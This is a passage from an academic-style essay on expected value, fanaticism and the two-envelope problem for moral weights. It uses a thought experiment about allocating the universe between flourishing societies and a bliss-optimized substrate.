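A cap of 10,000 gives an expected weight of 100, and a cap of one trillion gives an expected weight of one million. The median weight is about 4 in both cases. The cap determines the expected weight, but evidence about typical substrates would hardly help to choose between these caps. Ord makes the same point about distributions of this kind in *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), where he notes how much depends on whether the upper limit is really infinite or "perhaps just 10^100".

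The cap affects the allocation itself less. If the minimum weight is m instead of 1, the expected weight is √(mC). Someone whose distribution starts at 0.001 would therefore give the substrate everything if the cap were above 1,000 and nothing if it were below. Above 1,000, raising the cap changes only how much else the civilization should sacrifice to produce the substrate.

Physics offers some candidates for the cap. Lloyd calculates in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* that a computer with energy E can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. For a one-kilogram computer, counting all its mass as energy, the limit is about 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives a limit a thousand times lower for computers that do many calculations in parallel, and a billion times lower for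 those that do them one after another. For a more realistic design that stores information in atomic nuclei, the parallel limit is about 10⁴⁰.

Minds can run in parallel, so the relevant limits are the two for parallel computation, about 5.4 × 10⁴⁷ and 10⁴⁰, which differ by a factor of about 54 million. If the cap on weight were proportional to the limit on computation, switching from one limit to the other would change the expected weight in the Pareto example by a factor of about 7,300.

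If flourishing societies used the same hardware as the substrate, however, the speed of that hardware would cancel out. The cap on weight would then depend on how much computation each kind of mind needs for a given amount of welfare. Suppose, for illustration, that a human-like mind needs 10¹⁵ operations for a second of good experience, and that the smallest possible mind could have an equally good second with a thousand. The cap would be one trillion. If the smallest mind needed 10¹² operations, the cap would be 1,000. The actual figure depends on what consciousness requires, which the physics of computation does not determine. The speed of the best hardware would count in full only if flourishing societies had to remain biological.

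The physical limits suggest that the total is finite. *Computational capacity of the universe* applies the limit on operations, and a limit on memory, to the whole universe. *Beyond Existential Risk* adds that, on the most widely accepted theories, the matter and energy in the accessible universe can be arranged in only finitely many ways. A civilization certain of those theories could be sure that the expected weight was finite, though perhaps extremely large.

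A heavy-tailed distribution over weights need not give an extreme expected weight. *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that a heavy tail alone does not establish that the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, because the result also depends on the distribution's parameters and upper limit. In the Pareto example, if the exponent were 1.5 instead of 0.5, the tail would still be heavy, but the mean without any cap would be only three times the minimum. With a minimum of 0.001, the expected weight would be 0.003, and flourishing societies would get the whole universe. An argument for the substrate therefore needs evidence about how quickly credence should fall as the weight rises. The survey answers and anecdotes about human ecstasy provide almost no such evidence at weights of a billion.

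### Ever more extreme hypotheses

*Beyond Existential Risk* uses a regress to show how hard it is to stop at any particular weight. If you think the best use of resources is probably ten times as good as typical uses but might be a thousand times as good, the thousandfold view may account for most of the expected value even though you think it less likely. You should then also consider a view on which the best use is a hundred thousand times as good. The stakes are a hundred times higher, and given how little anyone knows, it seems unreasonable to be a hundred times less confident in this view, so it contributes more to the expected value than the thousandfold view does. A view on which the best use is ten billion times as good contributes even more, and so on.

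As an illustration, a 10% chance of a factor of 1,000 contributes 100 to the expectation, a 1% chance of a factor of 100,000 contributes 1,000, and a 0.1% chance of a factor of ten billion contributes ten million. If the series continues this way without end, the expectation exceeds every finite number. The contributions eventually shrink if credence starts to fall faster than the stakes rise. For example, if each hypothesis had a hundred times the stakes of the one before but only a two-hundredth of the credence, each contribution would be half the previous one and the total would be finite. But it would be odd to hold such credences only because they gave a convenient answer.

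*Beyond Existential Risk* takes the regress as a reason to distrust the ways of comparing moral theories that lead to it, since they seem to give too much influence to views with extreme upsides. A civilization could also block the regress by insisting on a physical cap, but only if it had zero credence in hypotheses without one, because even a one-in-a-trillion credence in an infinite expectation makes the overall expectation infinite.

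*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) contains a formal result behind the difficulty. In its setup, an agent chooses an input to an unknown environment and gets a number back. The agent gives some probability to every computable rule that fits its observations. These probabilities may shrink quickly, but they must stay above some positive computable function.

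As n increases, the largest output of any of the first n rules in a list repeatedly overtakes every function a computer could calculate, because even a short program can describe an enormous number. So if utility has no limit, there is some series of hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink. Infinitely many hypotheses then each add at least 1 to the expected utility or subtract at least 1 from it, so the sum does not converge. A computable utility function must therefore be bounded to give every option a definite expected utility.

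de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extends the result from single choices to whole policies and lists possible ways out. The agent could consider fewer hypotheses, use a utility function that no computer can calculate, or care about something other than its own perceptions. The simplest remedy may be to bound utility. For the allocation problem, considering fewer hypotheses would mean declaring some weights impossible, and the civilization would have to say which.

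The St. Petersburg game is the best-known gamble with an infinite expected value. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, since ½ × 2, ¼ × 4 and ⅛ × 8 are all 1. The sum is infinite, although half of all games pay only 2.

If the substrate's weight had this distribution, ordinary expected value theory would give no reason to prefer a universe full of substrate to one with only 1% as much, because both would have infinite expected value. Every share above zero would be equally good, so the all-or-nothing result would disappear.

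Ord tries to restore the distinction with hyperreal numbers, an extension of the ordinary numbers that contains infinitely many sizes of infinity. Ord tracks how a sum grows instead of what it approaches. In the St. Petersburg game, prizes of at most n contribute about log₂ n to the expected value, so the whole game is worth about log₂ ω, where ω is the infinite number corresponding to the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on. A 50% chance of playing the game is then worth exactly half as much as playing it for certain. Under this method, giving the substrate 100% of the universe is also infinitely better than giving it 1%, which restores the original allocation.

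This depends on adding up the prizes in order of size. Ord notes that adding them by number of tosses gives ω, a much larger infinity, and acknowledges that there is not yet a principled reason to measure with ω instead of some other infinite number. The choice does not affect comparisons between different shares of the same substrate, but it could affect comparisons between two substrates with different infinite expectations.

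Averaging over independent gambles does not help when expectations are infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reviews how standard results about diversification and risk sharing fail in this case. If each galaxy's weight were drawn independently from the uncapped Pareto distribution with exponent 0.5, the average over many galaxies would tend to grow in proportion to their number, because a larger sample is likely to include a much more extreme draw.

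### When the expectation is undefined

An infinite expectation at least points in one direction. When enormous goods and enormous harms are both possible, the expectation may point nowhere. The philosophers Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the standard example in 2004, the Pasadena game. A coin is again tossed until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, the payoff is 2ⁿ/n when n is odd and −2ⁿ/n when n is even. The contributions to the expected value are

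1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …

The sum of these contributions approaches about 0.69 when they are added in this order, but about 0.35 when each positive term is followed by two negative ones. Other orders can make it approach any number. Nothing about the game makes one order correct, so the game has no expected value.

Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that, in real decisions, the value of the future may have no expected value. Wilkinson assumes that lives matter equally whenever they occur, that the value of an outcome is the sum of the value in each life, and that a prospect is as good as its expected value. If the future has no expected value, these assumptions leave every option incomparable with every other. They do not even imply that two breakfast cereals with identical consequences are equally good, or that it is better to save a child's life when nothing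 else changes.

One argument that the expectation is undefined is that somebody might someday play a Pasadena game for moral stakes. Any positive probability of this would be enough, because the expectation remains undefined when the game is mixed with something else. Wilkinson doubts that the argument is decisive. We might know that nobody will ever play the game, and it could be reasonable to assign some probability to every possible outcome without assigning some to every possible pattern of probabilities.

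A more developed argument uses a model of the distant future. Civilization spreads into many clusters, and the expansion of space eventually carries them so far apart that no disaster can spread between them. Each cluster may die out or found new ones, and founding is at least as likely as dying. Total value is proportional to the number of years that all the clusters last, and it is equally likely to be positive or negative. To represent the result, Wilkinson uses a simpler distribution called the Aquila game, in which the probability density of a total value v is

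p(v) = a / (b + |v|√|v|),

for positive constants a and b. For large values, the density falls in proportion to |v|^(−1.5), exactly as in the Pareto example with exponent 0.5, but now in both directions. The positive half contributes infinity to the expectation and the negative half contributes minus infinity, so there is no total.

The accelerating expansion that isolates the clusters also limits the affectable universe to about 20 billion galaxies, so if standard cosmology were complete, the clusters could not keep multiplying forever as they do in the model. Wilkinson replies that we do not know that endless growth is impossible. Some speculative physics would let a civilization create new universes, for instance, and a small probability of such growth is enough for the argument.

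The total has this kind of tail only when clusters are exactly as likely to found new ones as to die. If founding is more likely, the clusters might never all die out. The total would then be infinite, and Wilkinson sets infinite outcomes aside. If dying is more likely, the expected total is finite when the rates are known, but uncertainty about the rates can make it infinite.

Ord gives a simpler case of the same effect. A civilization with a constant yearly extinction risk of h lasts 1/h years on average. If you spread your credence evenly over all risks between zero and 1%, the expected duration is infinite, because risks near zero contribute so much. If you exclude risks below one in a trillion per year, the expected duration falls to about 2,300 years. So an infinite expectation can come from a part of the model that has little effect once there is any limit. In the Pareto example, by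 contrast, the expected weight stays enormous under any generous cap.

### Ranking allocations without an expectation

Wilkinson considers giving up risk neutrality, since a civilization that cared less about each additional unit of value than about the last could again compare its options. The alternative is to extend expected value theory to the cases it can't yet handle, without changing its results in ordinary ones.

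An earlier extension, Relative Expectation Theory, compares the worst outcomes of two options, then the next worst, and so on up to the best, and averages the differences. It correctly ranks an Aquila game with a bonus above the same game without one. But it cannot compare the game with a sure outcome of zero, so it offers no guidance on whether to reduce extinction risk.

The extension Wilkinson defends is called Invariant Value Theory. Arrange an option's outcomes from worst to best, and let v(P) be the value that lies a fraction P of the way along, measured by probability. Remove a slice of probability ε from each end, add up the rest, and see what total it approaches as the slices shrink to nothing:

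IV = lim(ε→0) ∫ v(P) dP, from ε to 1 − ε.

This differs from tail discounting, which permanently removes a slice of fixed size. The two sides of the Aquila game always cancel, so its value is 0. A stronger version of the theory applies the same procedure to the difference between two options, and can compare some options that have no finite value on their own.

The theory gives the same all-or-nothing result when applied to the allocation model. A universe with a share x of substrate is worth 1 + x(w − 1), so at each point along the distribution, the values of universes with shares x and z differ by (x − z)(w − 1). The larger share is better if the invariant value of w, which takes the place of the expected weight, is above 1, and worse if it is below 1.

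If the weight is distributed symmetrically around 0.001, with equally heavy tails of bliss and suffering, its invariant value is 0.001 and flourishing societies get everything. But if the tail of bliss is even slightly heavier, the invariant value can be infinite, in which case the substrate gets everything. Wilkinson accepts a similar implication for the future in general. When the possible values of the future lean towards the positive, any increase in that lean is better than any finite benefit to people alive now. A civilization can therefore use the theory to rank its options only if it can tell which of two very remote possibilities is slightly more likely.

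The results change if the heavy tail is in the amount of future life, as in Wilkinson's model, rather than in the value of each unit. Suppose the substrate's weight is as in the original cases, but the total resources are unknown and follow an uncapped Pareto distribution with exponent 0.5, independently of the weight. For very large T, the probability that a universe of flourishing societies is worth more than T is 1/√T. Making everything a billion times as valuable raises that probability only by a factor of about 32,000, the square root of a billion. The remote case in which the substrate is that valuable has a credence of one in a million, so it adds only about 0.03/√T to the substrate's probability of exceeding T. The likely weight of 0.001 adds another 0.03/√T. A universe of substrate is therefore about a sixteenth as likely as a universe of flourishing societies to exceed any very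 high total.

Invariant Value Theory in its stronger version decides between such options by comparing their extreme tails. In the remote and moderate cases, this amounts to choosing the share with the highest expected square root of 1 + x(w − 1), which is how a risk-averse person might choose if the size were fixed. In the suffering case, the positive tail outweighs the negative one. The verdicts are very different from those of ordinary expected value:

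| Case | Best share when total resources are fixed | Best share when total resources have the Pareto tail |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | 100% substrate | about 0.1% substrate |
| Moderate | 100% substrate | about 97% substrate |
| Suffering | 0% settled | 100% settled |

Ord's method leads to the same verdicts, since it also adds up value in order of size. But if the civilization in the remote case learned how large its resources were, it would want to switch to 100% substrate, whatever the size. If it knows this in advance, it has good reason to distrust its original decision.

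Wilkinson acknowledges a related problem, which is that the stronger version of Invariant Value Theory violates Independence. This is the principle that if one option is at least as good as another, it remains so when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third. Wilkinson replies that any theory that keeps Independence in these cases must give up some other very plausible condition. That defends the theory against its rivals, but the civilization still has two incompatible ways of extending expected value to the same choice. It can work out the best allocation for each possible size and follow that allocation if it is the same for every size, which gives the substrate everything in the remote case. Or it can combine the sizes first and compare the tails, which gives the substrate a thousandth.

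## Whether the result depends on the unit of measurement

Every calculation so far has set the value of a flourishing society at 1 and treated the substrate's weight as uncertain. A civilization could instead set the substrate's weight at 1 and treat the value of a flourishing society as uncertain. If it then took expected values in the same way, it could reach the opposite allocation.

Brian Tomasik, on the website Reducing Suffering, illustrates the problem with a choice between sparing one human and sparing two elephants from pain. Suppose you have 50% credence that each individual's pain counts equally, and 50% that it counts in proportion to the individual's number of neurons. Tomasik uses an outdated count of 23 billion neurons for an elephant and 85 billion for a human, and rounds the elephant-to-human ratio to a quarter.

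If the unit is the value of sparing the human, sparing the two elephants is worth 2 if individuals count equally and 0.5 if neurons matter. The average is 1.25, so you should apparently help the elephants. But if the unit is the value of sparing the two elephants, sparing the human is worth 0.5 if individuals count equally and 2 if neurons matter. The average is again 1.25, so you should apparently help the human.

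The puzzle resembles the two envelopes paradox, in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another and you choose one without looking inside. The other envelope seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, which averages 1.25 times your amount, so switching seems better. But the same argument would apply if you had chosen the other envelope, so it must contain a mistake.

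In the remote case, setting flourishing societies at 1 gives the substrate an expected weight of about 1,000. With the substrate at 1, flourishing societies are worth a billionth if the substrate has its enormous weight, and 1,000 otherwise. Their expected worth is

0.000001 × 0.000000001 + 0.999999 × 1,000,

which is also about 1,000. The civilization should now give flourishing societies everything. In the moderate case, the substrate's expected weight is about 500 with societies as the unit, and the societies' expected worth is about 950 with the substrate as the unit.

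The suffering case can't be reversed in this way. The machinery probably doesn't suffer at all, and a civilization can't use zero suffering as the unit for measuring the worth of its societies.

### Where the reversal comes from

*Four Formal Versions of The Two-Envelope Paradox* (Ackermans, 2025) traces one form of the paradox to a unit whose own value varies. Suppose the envelopes contain $50 and $100. Switching gains you $50 if you hold the $50 and loses you $50 if you hold the $100, so on average you gain nothing. The figure of 1.25 comes from averaging the doubling of your money in the first case with the halving in the second. That calculation uses "the amount in my envelope" as its unit, which is $50 in one case and $100 in the other. The total in both envelopes is a safe unit because it is $150 either way, and each envelope then has an expected value of half the total.

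The same mistake can occur with moral weights. Let S be the worth of a galaxy of substrate and F the worth of a galaxy of flourishing societies. A maximizer of expected value should compare E[S] with E[F]. Either can be the numerator, because E[F]/E[S] is the reciprocal of E[S]/E[F]. The expected ratios E[S/F] and E[F/S] are not generally reciprocals, and in the remote case both are about 1,000.

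An expected ratio is still a reliable guide if the unit has the same finite expected value under every hypothesis, a condition that Ackermans calls ratio commensurability. Suppose F has expected value z under each hypothesis, and that hypothesis i has credence pᵢ and fixes the ratio S/F at rᵢ. Then

E[S] = Σ pᵢ z rᵢ = z E[S/F],

so the expected ratio differs from the expected value only by the constant z. Setting flourishing societies at 1 therefore assumes that they are worth just as much if the substrate matters enormously as if it hardly matters. Setting the substrate at 1 assumes that the substrate's worth is constant, and that the uncertainty is about how much flourishing societies matter.

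Many intermediate assumptions are possible. Let k be the worth of a flourishing society if the substrate has its high weight W, divided by its worth if the substrate has its low weight of 0.001. Moving a unit of resources from societies to the substrate gains k(W − 1) in the first possibility and loses 0.999 in the second. If the credence in the high weight is p, the substrate should get everything when

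pk(W − 1) > 0.999(1 − p).

The suffering case works similarly, with k as the worth of a society if the machinery suffers, divided by its worth if it doesn't.

| Case | k with societies as the unit | k with the substrate as the unit | k above which the original verdict holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | 1 | one trillionth | about 0.001 |
| Moderate | 1 | one ten-millionth | about 0.0019 |
| Suffering | 1 | undefined | about 0.001 |

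The original verdicts therefore hold even if a flourishing society is worth hundreds of times less in the possibility where the substrate, or the machinery's suffering, matters enormously. They fail only if k is extremely small or has no value at all.

Fixing the unit does not help when expectations are infinite. Ackermans describes a coin with a two-thirds chance of landing tails. If it first lands heads on toss n, one envelope gets $2ⁿ and the other gets twice as much. Suppose the weights of two kinds of substrate followed this pattern. Whatever weight the civilization discovered for one kind, it would expect the other's to be at least 10% higher. It could predict this before studying either, although it had no reason to prefer one to the other. According to Ackermans, this happens because any finite amount disappoints someone who expected an infinite one, and that is no reason to switch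 in advance.

### One scale or several

Tomasik argues that k has a definite value when the uncertainty is about facts but not when it is about values. Suppose you care only about pleasure, measured by how many neurons fire each second in certain regions of the brain. Scientists have studied humans closely, so you know that one human's pleasure is 1. Two elephants' pleasure is equally likely to be 1/2 or 2. If you create two happy elephants instead of one happy human, you either lose 0.5 or gain 1, for an average gain of 0.25. You can't reverse this argument, because the human's pleasure is 1 in both possibilities.

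Now suppose you know all the neuroscience and are unsure only whether to care about individuals or neurons. You then have two utility functions. The human is worth 1 on both, while the elephants together are worth 2 if you count individuals and 1/2 if you count neurons. With equal credence in each view, the elephants have the higher expected value, 1.25 to 1. But rescaling a utility function doesn't change the choices it implies, so you could just as well multiply the neuron-based one by 1,000. The human would then have the higher expected value, 500.5 to 251. Tomasik sees no correct scale for comparing the two functions, and so no correct answer. Rules that equalize the range or variance of each view's values would supply a scale, but only by stipulation.

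A civilization can't remove the dependence on the unit by spreading its credence over several values of k. Suppose that in the remote case it has equal credence in k = 1 and k = one trillionth. The average of k is about 0.5, far above 0.001, so the substrate gets everything. But the civilization could just as well average 1/k, which gives about 500 billion. That corresponds to a k of two trillionths, so flourishing societies get everything.

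If Tomasik is right, the most important task is to work out whether uncertainty about the substrate's weight is about facts or values. Whether a piece of hardware feels anything, and how intensely, look like factual questions, but whether a billion times the intensity makes an experience a billion times as good is a question about values. How much to care about the simplest physical processes is harder to classify. Tomasik thinks this is partly a moral choice, while someone who thinks there is always a fact about what a system feels would treat more of it as factual.

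### Human experience as the unit

Holden Karnofsky faced the same problem in 2018, when the foundation Open Philanthropy was deciding how to divide its money between causes. He compared a view on which a chicken has at least 1% of a human's moral weight with one on which it has none. If the unit is an improved human life, a 10% credence in the first view makes a chicken worth at least 0.1% of a human. That could send a lot of money to chickens, since the foundation estimated that campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar.

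If the unit is an improved chicken life, a human life is worth at most 100 on the first view and an astronomical number on the second. A 10% credence in the second view then has almost the same effect as certainty in it. Karnofsky found the human unit more intuitive, because it seems right that more is at stake in the world if animals matter. But he knew of no clear principle for choosing it, and this problem was one of his reasons for dividing the money among worldviews.

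This understates the case for preferring one unit to the other. St. Jules (2024, *Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights*) points out that if chickens may not matter at all, using them as the unit means dividing by zero, and every other animal's expected weight becomes infinite or undefined. The astronomical number comes from this division. Learning that chickens feel nothing would give us no reason to think human lives matter more than we had supposed. The same argument rules out the substrate as a unit for any civilization that thinks the substrate might not be conscious. It doesn't settle the remote case as stated, because the weight there is never below 0.001.

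St. Jules also gives a positive argument for the human unit, and explicitly applies it to aliens and artificial systems. We know how bad suffering is from having suffered, and our theories of consciousness are attempts to explain that experience. If scientists discovered that the brain has 86 billion neurons instead of 100 billion, a headache would matter just as much as before. The discovery that ice is water showed that the world contained more water than people had thought, but it didn't change the importance of the water they already drank. Discovering that a machine suffers would similarly show that the world contains more suffering than we thought, but human suffering would be just as bad as before, which means that k is 1 in the terms used above.

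However, a comment on the essay objected that if humans and aliens both followed this advice, each could end up favouring the other. People who don't yet know which species they belong to can predict that once they find out, they will accept a loss to shift resources to the other species, which looks like a mistake. In the remote case, a human civilization would give everything to the substrate. But a mind made of substrate, if it could reason and had the same credences about the ratio, would take its own bliss as the unit and give everything to human-like societies.

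Someone who finds $100 in an envelope can avoid the mistake by asking how likely $50 and $200 were to begin with. The comment suggested doing the same with welfare, by estimating how intense experience was likely to be and comparing that with the intensity of ours, but it is hard to see where such an estimate could come from. St. Jules replies that humans and aliens have different evidence, because neither can feel what the other feels, and that they could trade instead of making sacrifices to help each other. This explains why they disagree, but not why a person who foresees both points of view should act on only one of them.

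Another commenter questioned whether experience can fix the scale. A robot without feelings could learn that breaking an arm is ten times as bad as stubbing a toe. Telling it that a stubbed toe has a value of minus one would add nothing, because its theory contains only ratios. If our theories are like the robot's, feeling the pain ourselves can't show that it is equally bad under each of them. For example, humans might have far more welfare if welfare grows with the square of the number of neurons than if it grows in proportion to that number. St. Jules answers that both theories explain the same pain, which is as bad as it feels whichever is correct. Even if the objection succeeds, it would strengthen a gigantic mind's claim rather than protect flourishing societies from it. Humans would also matter more on the hypothesis that favours such a mind, so k would be above 1.

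St. Jules credits part of this approach to Derek Shiller, who defended Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' moral weights in a similar way in 2024. Shiller's scale fixes 0 as not existing as a being with welfare and 1 as a human's capacity for welfare. The estimates assume hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain matter. Their uncertainty is about a question of fact, namely how well evidence such as brain size and behaviour indicates what an animal can feel.

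Even for factual questions, the choice of unit can greatly change the expected weights. Suppose you have 99% credence that an elephant and a fruit fly have equal capacities for welfare, and 1% that the elephant's is a million times greater. If the fly's weight is set at 1, the elephant's expected weight is about 10,000. If the elephant's is set at 1, the fly's is about 0.99. Similarly, if the unit is a human, another mind's weight can be a billion if it vastly exceeds us, but can only fall towards zero if we vastly exceed it. Using a human unit therefore raises the expected weight of both tiny minds, because size might not matter, and gigantic ones, because it might matter enormously. Shiller can reply that this asymmetry is correct if human welfare is what we know best. He also warns against extending the method straightforwardly to non-biological systems, which would probably include an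 optimized substrate.

### Bliss that no human has felt

The lack of any human experience like the substrate's isn't by itself a reason to give up the human unit, because only the unit has to be familiar. Astronomers, for example, measure distances to other galaxies in units based on the size of Earth's orbit. If all the uncertainty is factual, k is 1, and tail dominance returns in full. But using the human unit provides no evidence about how probable a weight of one billion is.

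The human unit works best for a substrate made of many small minds with pleasures that humans know, since its enormous weight would come from the number of minds. Tomasik accepts this kind of reasoning. With a fixed exchange rate between human suffering and any suffering a hydrogen atom might have, the number of atoms can make them overwhelmingly important without a two envelopes problem. The problem arises only when the exchange rate itself is morally uncertain.

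St. Jules considers the possibility that a brain contains many overlapping conscious systems, some differing by a single neuron. Their number might grow exponentially with brain size, so one whale could have more expected moral weight than all living humans. He regards whether to count these systems separately as a moral question.

In the suffering case, if the machinery's enormous suffering would consist of separate programs in intense pain, the uncertainty is mostly factual, and a maximizer should still leave the universe empty. If it would consist of a vast number of overlapping minds in each computer, the human unit may not determine k, and the argument no longer supports leaving the universe empty.

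The human unit also leaves open how value increases with the intensity of an experience. Suppose everyone agrees that the substrate's bliss is a billion times as intense as the average experience in a flourishing society. Its weight is one billion if value is proportional to intensity, but about 32,000 if value grows with the square root of intensity. If we give the two views equal credence and use the average experience as the unit, the expected weight is about 500 million.

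A civilization could also use the most intense human pleasure as the unit. If that pleasure is 100 times as intense as the average, the average experience is worth 1/100 on the proportional view and 1/10 on the square-root view. The substrate's expected worth is then about 91 million times that of flourishing societies. The expected weight therefore depends on which human experience is the unit, though here the substrate has the higher expected worth with either choice.

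The differences can be greater between theories of what welfare is. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) notes that such theories could conflict even if everyone agreed about the future, because digital minds might have few conscious experiences but strong desires. St. Jules acknowledges that using a human unit doesn't resolve this. If an unpleasant feeling is equally likely to matter twice or half as much as a particular human preference, each is worth 1.25 of the other in expectation, as with the elephants and the human. He proposes calculating separately for each human reference point and combining the results by a method that needs no common scale.

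Shiller suggests that theories can share a scale if they value the same thing for the same reasons. For example, someone might be unsure whether only pleasure and pain matter or autonomy matters too. Both theories value pleasure in the same way, so pleasure can serve as the common unit.

The results of applying this to the remote case depend on why the substrate might have a weight of only 0.001. Suppose the civilization is certain that the substrate contains a billion times as much pleasure per unit of resources as flourishing societies do. It has a credence of one in a million in hedonism, which gives the substrate a weight of one billion. The rest of its credence is in a richer theory, which gives the substrate a weight of 0.001.

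The richer theory might value pleasure exactly as hedonism does, and also value friendship, knowledge and achievement. To give the substrate a weight of 0.001, these other goods would have to make a flourishing society worth a trillion times as much as its pleasure alone. With pleasure as the common unit, the substrate would then be worth the same on both theories, and flourishing societies would get all the resources. Shiller's method would have the same effect as setting the substrate at 1. But few people value friendship a trillion times as much as the pleasure in their lives. If the other goods made a society worth 100 times its pleasure, the substrate would still have a weight of 10 million on the richer theory, and would be worth more than a flourishing society on both theories.

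A more plausible reason for the low weight is that bliss with no memory, thought or relationships around it is worth almost nothing. The richer theory could then agree with hedonism about the value of pleasures in ordinary lives, and those pleasures could be the common unit. Then k is the value of a society's pleasure alone divided by the society's total value. The substrate gets the whole universe unless friendship, knowledge and achievement make a flourishing society worth more than about 1,000 times as much as its pleasure alone. In the moderate case, the threshold is about 530 times.

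## Arguments for and against following expected value to the end

Even with an agreed unit, a civilization that maximized expected value in the remote case would give up a guaranteed good future for a one-in-a-million chance of a better one. Many people think this shows that maximizing expected value is a mistake, while others argue that every alternative is worse. Most of the debate concerns fanaticism, the thesis that any sure good is worse than any chance, however small, of some sufficiently great good.

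*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines fanaticism by comparing a safe option, which has value v for certain, with a risky option, which has value V with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Fanaticism is true if, for every probability ε above zero and every finite v, some finite V is large enough to make the risky option better.

Anyone who maximizes expected value and thinks value has no upper limit has to accept fanaticism. The risky option has an expected value of εV, which exceeds v whenever V is greater than v/ε. For example, if v is 1 and ε is one in a trillion, any V above one trillion is enough. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, point out that if no outcome could be worth more than some limit B, a maximizer would keep a sure v instead of accepting any probability below v/B, so fanaticism would be false.

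A negative version of the thesis holds that accepting any sure loss is better than running an arbitrarily small risk of some sufficiently great loss. In the suffering case, leaving the universe empty means a sure loss of the societies' value, while settling it carries a tiny risk of something far worse. Beckstead and Thomas think the negative version is especially hard to reject, because further years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

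Fanaticism is a weaker claim than expected value theory because it leaves open how large V has to be. Suppose a civilization maximizes the expected square root of value. Square roots also grow without limit, so this civilization accepts fanaticism. But it would trade a sure 1 for a one-in-a-million chance of V only if V were more than one trillion, so in the remote case it would prefer a universe of flourishing societies to a universe of substrate. Fanaticism could therefore be true even if maximizing expected value were the wrong choice in the remote case.

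### A chain of small trades

Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving ten years. Each further trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them, the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of getting 10^50,000 years.

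A civilization could trade away its future in the same way. It starts with a guaranteed universe of flourishing societies. In each trade, it switches to a substrate that has ten times the weight of its current option but a 1% lower probability of working. If the substrate fails, the universe is worth nothing.

| Trades made | Weight if it works | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (flourishing societies) | 100% |
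| 1 | 10 | 99% |
| 2 | 100 | 98.01% |
| 100 | 10^100 | 37% |
| 500 | 10^500 | 0.66% |
| 1,375 | 10^1,375 | just under one in a million |

The argument from this chain to fanaticism has two premises:

- **Minimal Trade-Offs.** There is some fixed proportion below 1, such as 99%, for which a sufficiently large increase in a prize always makes up for reducing its probability to that proportion.
- **Transitivity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

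Minimal Trade-Offs implies that we can choose the weights so that every option is better than the one before. Transitivity then implies that the last option is better than the guaranteed societies. The chain can continue down to any probability above zero, so fanaticism follows.

Someone who rejects fanaticism must therefore refuse one of the trades or give up transitivity. Beckstead and Thomas call the refusal timidity. On a timid view, there is some chance at a prize that is no worse than a very slightly lower chance at any other prize, however great. Wilkinson concedes that timidity may seem a minor drawback, since it conflicts with an intuition but causes no other obvious problem.

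Beckstead and Thomas make the refusal harder to defend with a raffle example. You have a 10% chance of winning, in which case a machine saves 1,000 lives. Suppose someone modifies the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives if you win, except that 1% of the time it partly fails and saves only 999. If you win, you will almost certainly save ten times as many people, and at worst you will save one fewer. The next modification changes these numbers to 100,000 and 998, and so on. After 1,000 modifications, you have a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people and otherwise save nobody. Anyone who thinks this is no better than the original 10% chance of saving 1,000 has to object to at least one modification, even though each risks only one life.

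Wilkinson's next argument relies on Scale Independence, the principle that multiplying the value of every outcome by the same positive number doesn't change which option is better. Suppose a civilization thinks that a one-in-a-million chance of a prize is never better than a sure value of 1, however great the prize. It might still prefer such a gamble to a sure 0.01. But multiplying all the values in that choice by 100 turns the sure 0.01 into a sure 1, so the civilization has to refuse the gamble, which violates Scale Independence.

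The civilization could instead say that no prize with a one-in-a-million chance is better than a sure good, even one as small as a single pleasant second. Then there must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that no prize at the lower probability is better than a trivial prize at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. However, someone who thinks value has a ceiling already denies Scale Independence, so the argument works best against people who think value adds up without limit but want to avoid what that implies about risk.

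### Events that nobody can affect

The chain is more persuasive if each trade follows from something more basic than an intuition about trades. Beckstead and Thomas's argument can rest on Separability, a principle Russell (2021) discusses in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*. Under Separability, one option is better than another if and only if it remains better when we add the same distant events to both, whether or not we know what they are. It seems obvious that a civilization deciding how to use its own galaxies can ignore galaxies it will never reach.

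Suppose a scientific hypothesis has a probability of 99%. Plan A creates 10 units of value if the hypothesis is true, and plan B creates 1 unit if it is false. Plan A is clearly better. Now suppose a galaxy beyond the civilization's reach contains 1 unit of value if the hypothesis is true and nothing if it is false.

| | Hypothesis true (99%) | Hypothesis false (1%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 0 |
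| Plan B | 0 | 1 |
| Unreachable galaxy | 1 | 0 |
| Plan A with the galaxy | 11 | 0 |
| Plan B with the galaxy | 1 | 1 |

By Separability, plan A is still better when we include the galaxy. The total is then a 99% chance of 11 under plan A and a certain 1 under plan B, so the civilization has accepted the first trade in the chain. Similar examples lead it to accept each later trade, and transitivity then implies that the last option in the chain is better than the first.

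On a timid view, the right choice must therefore sometimes depend on what exists in galaxies we cannot reach. Beckstead and Thomas calculate that, in some cases, a timid view fails to favour an option that would create a trillion times as many good lives with a trillion times the probability, solely because of what might exist in a galaxy that neither this option nor the alternative affects.

Wilkinson uses a weaker principle called Background Independence, which covers only distant events whose value is known. Without it, the best use of the universe could depend on how well people lived in ancient Egypt, even though no one can change that now. Philosophers have long used this Egyptology objection against the view that a population's value depends on its average welfare, which implies that the happiness of ancient Egyptians affects whether it is good to create another person now.

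### What the civilization would decide if it knew more

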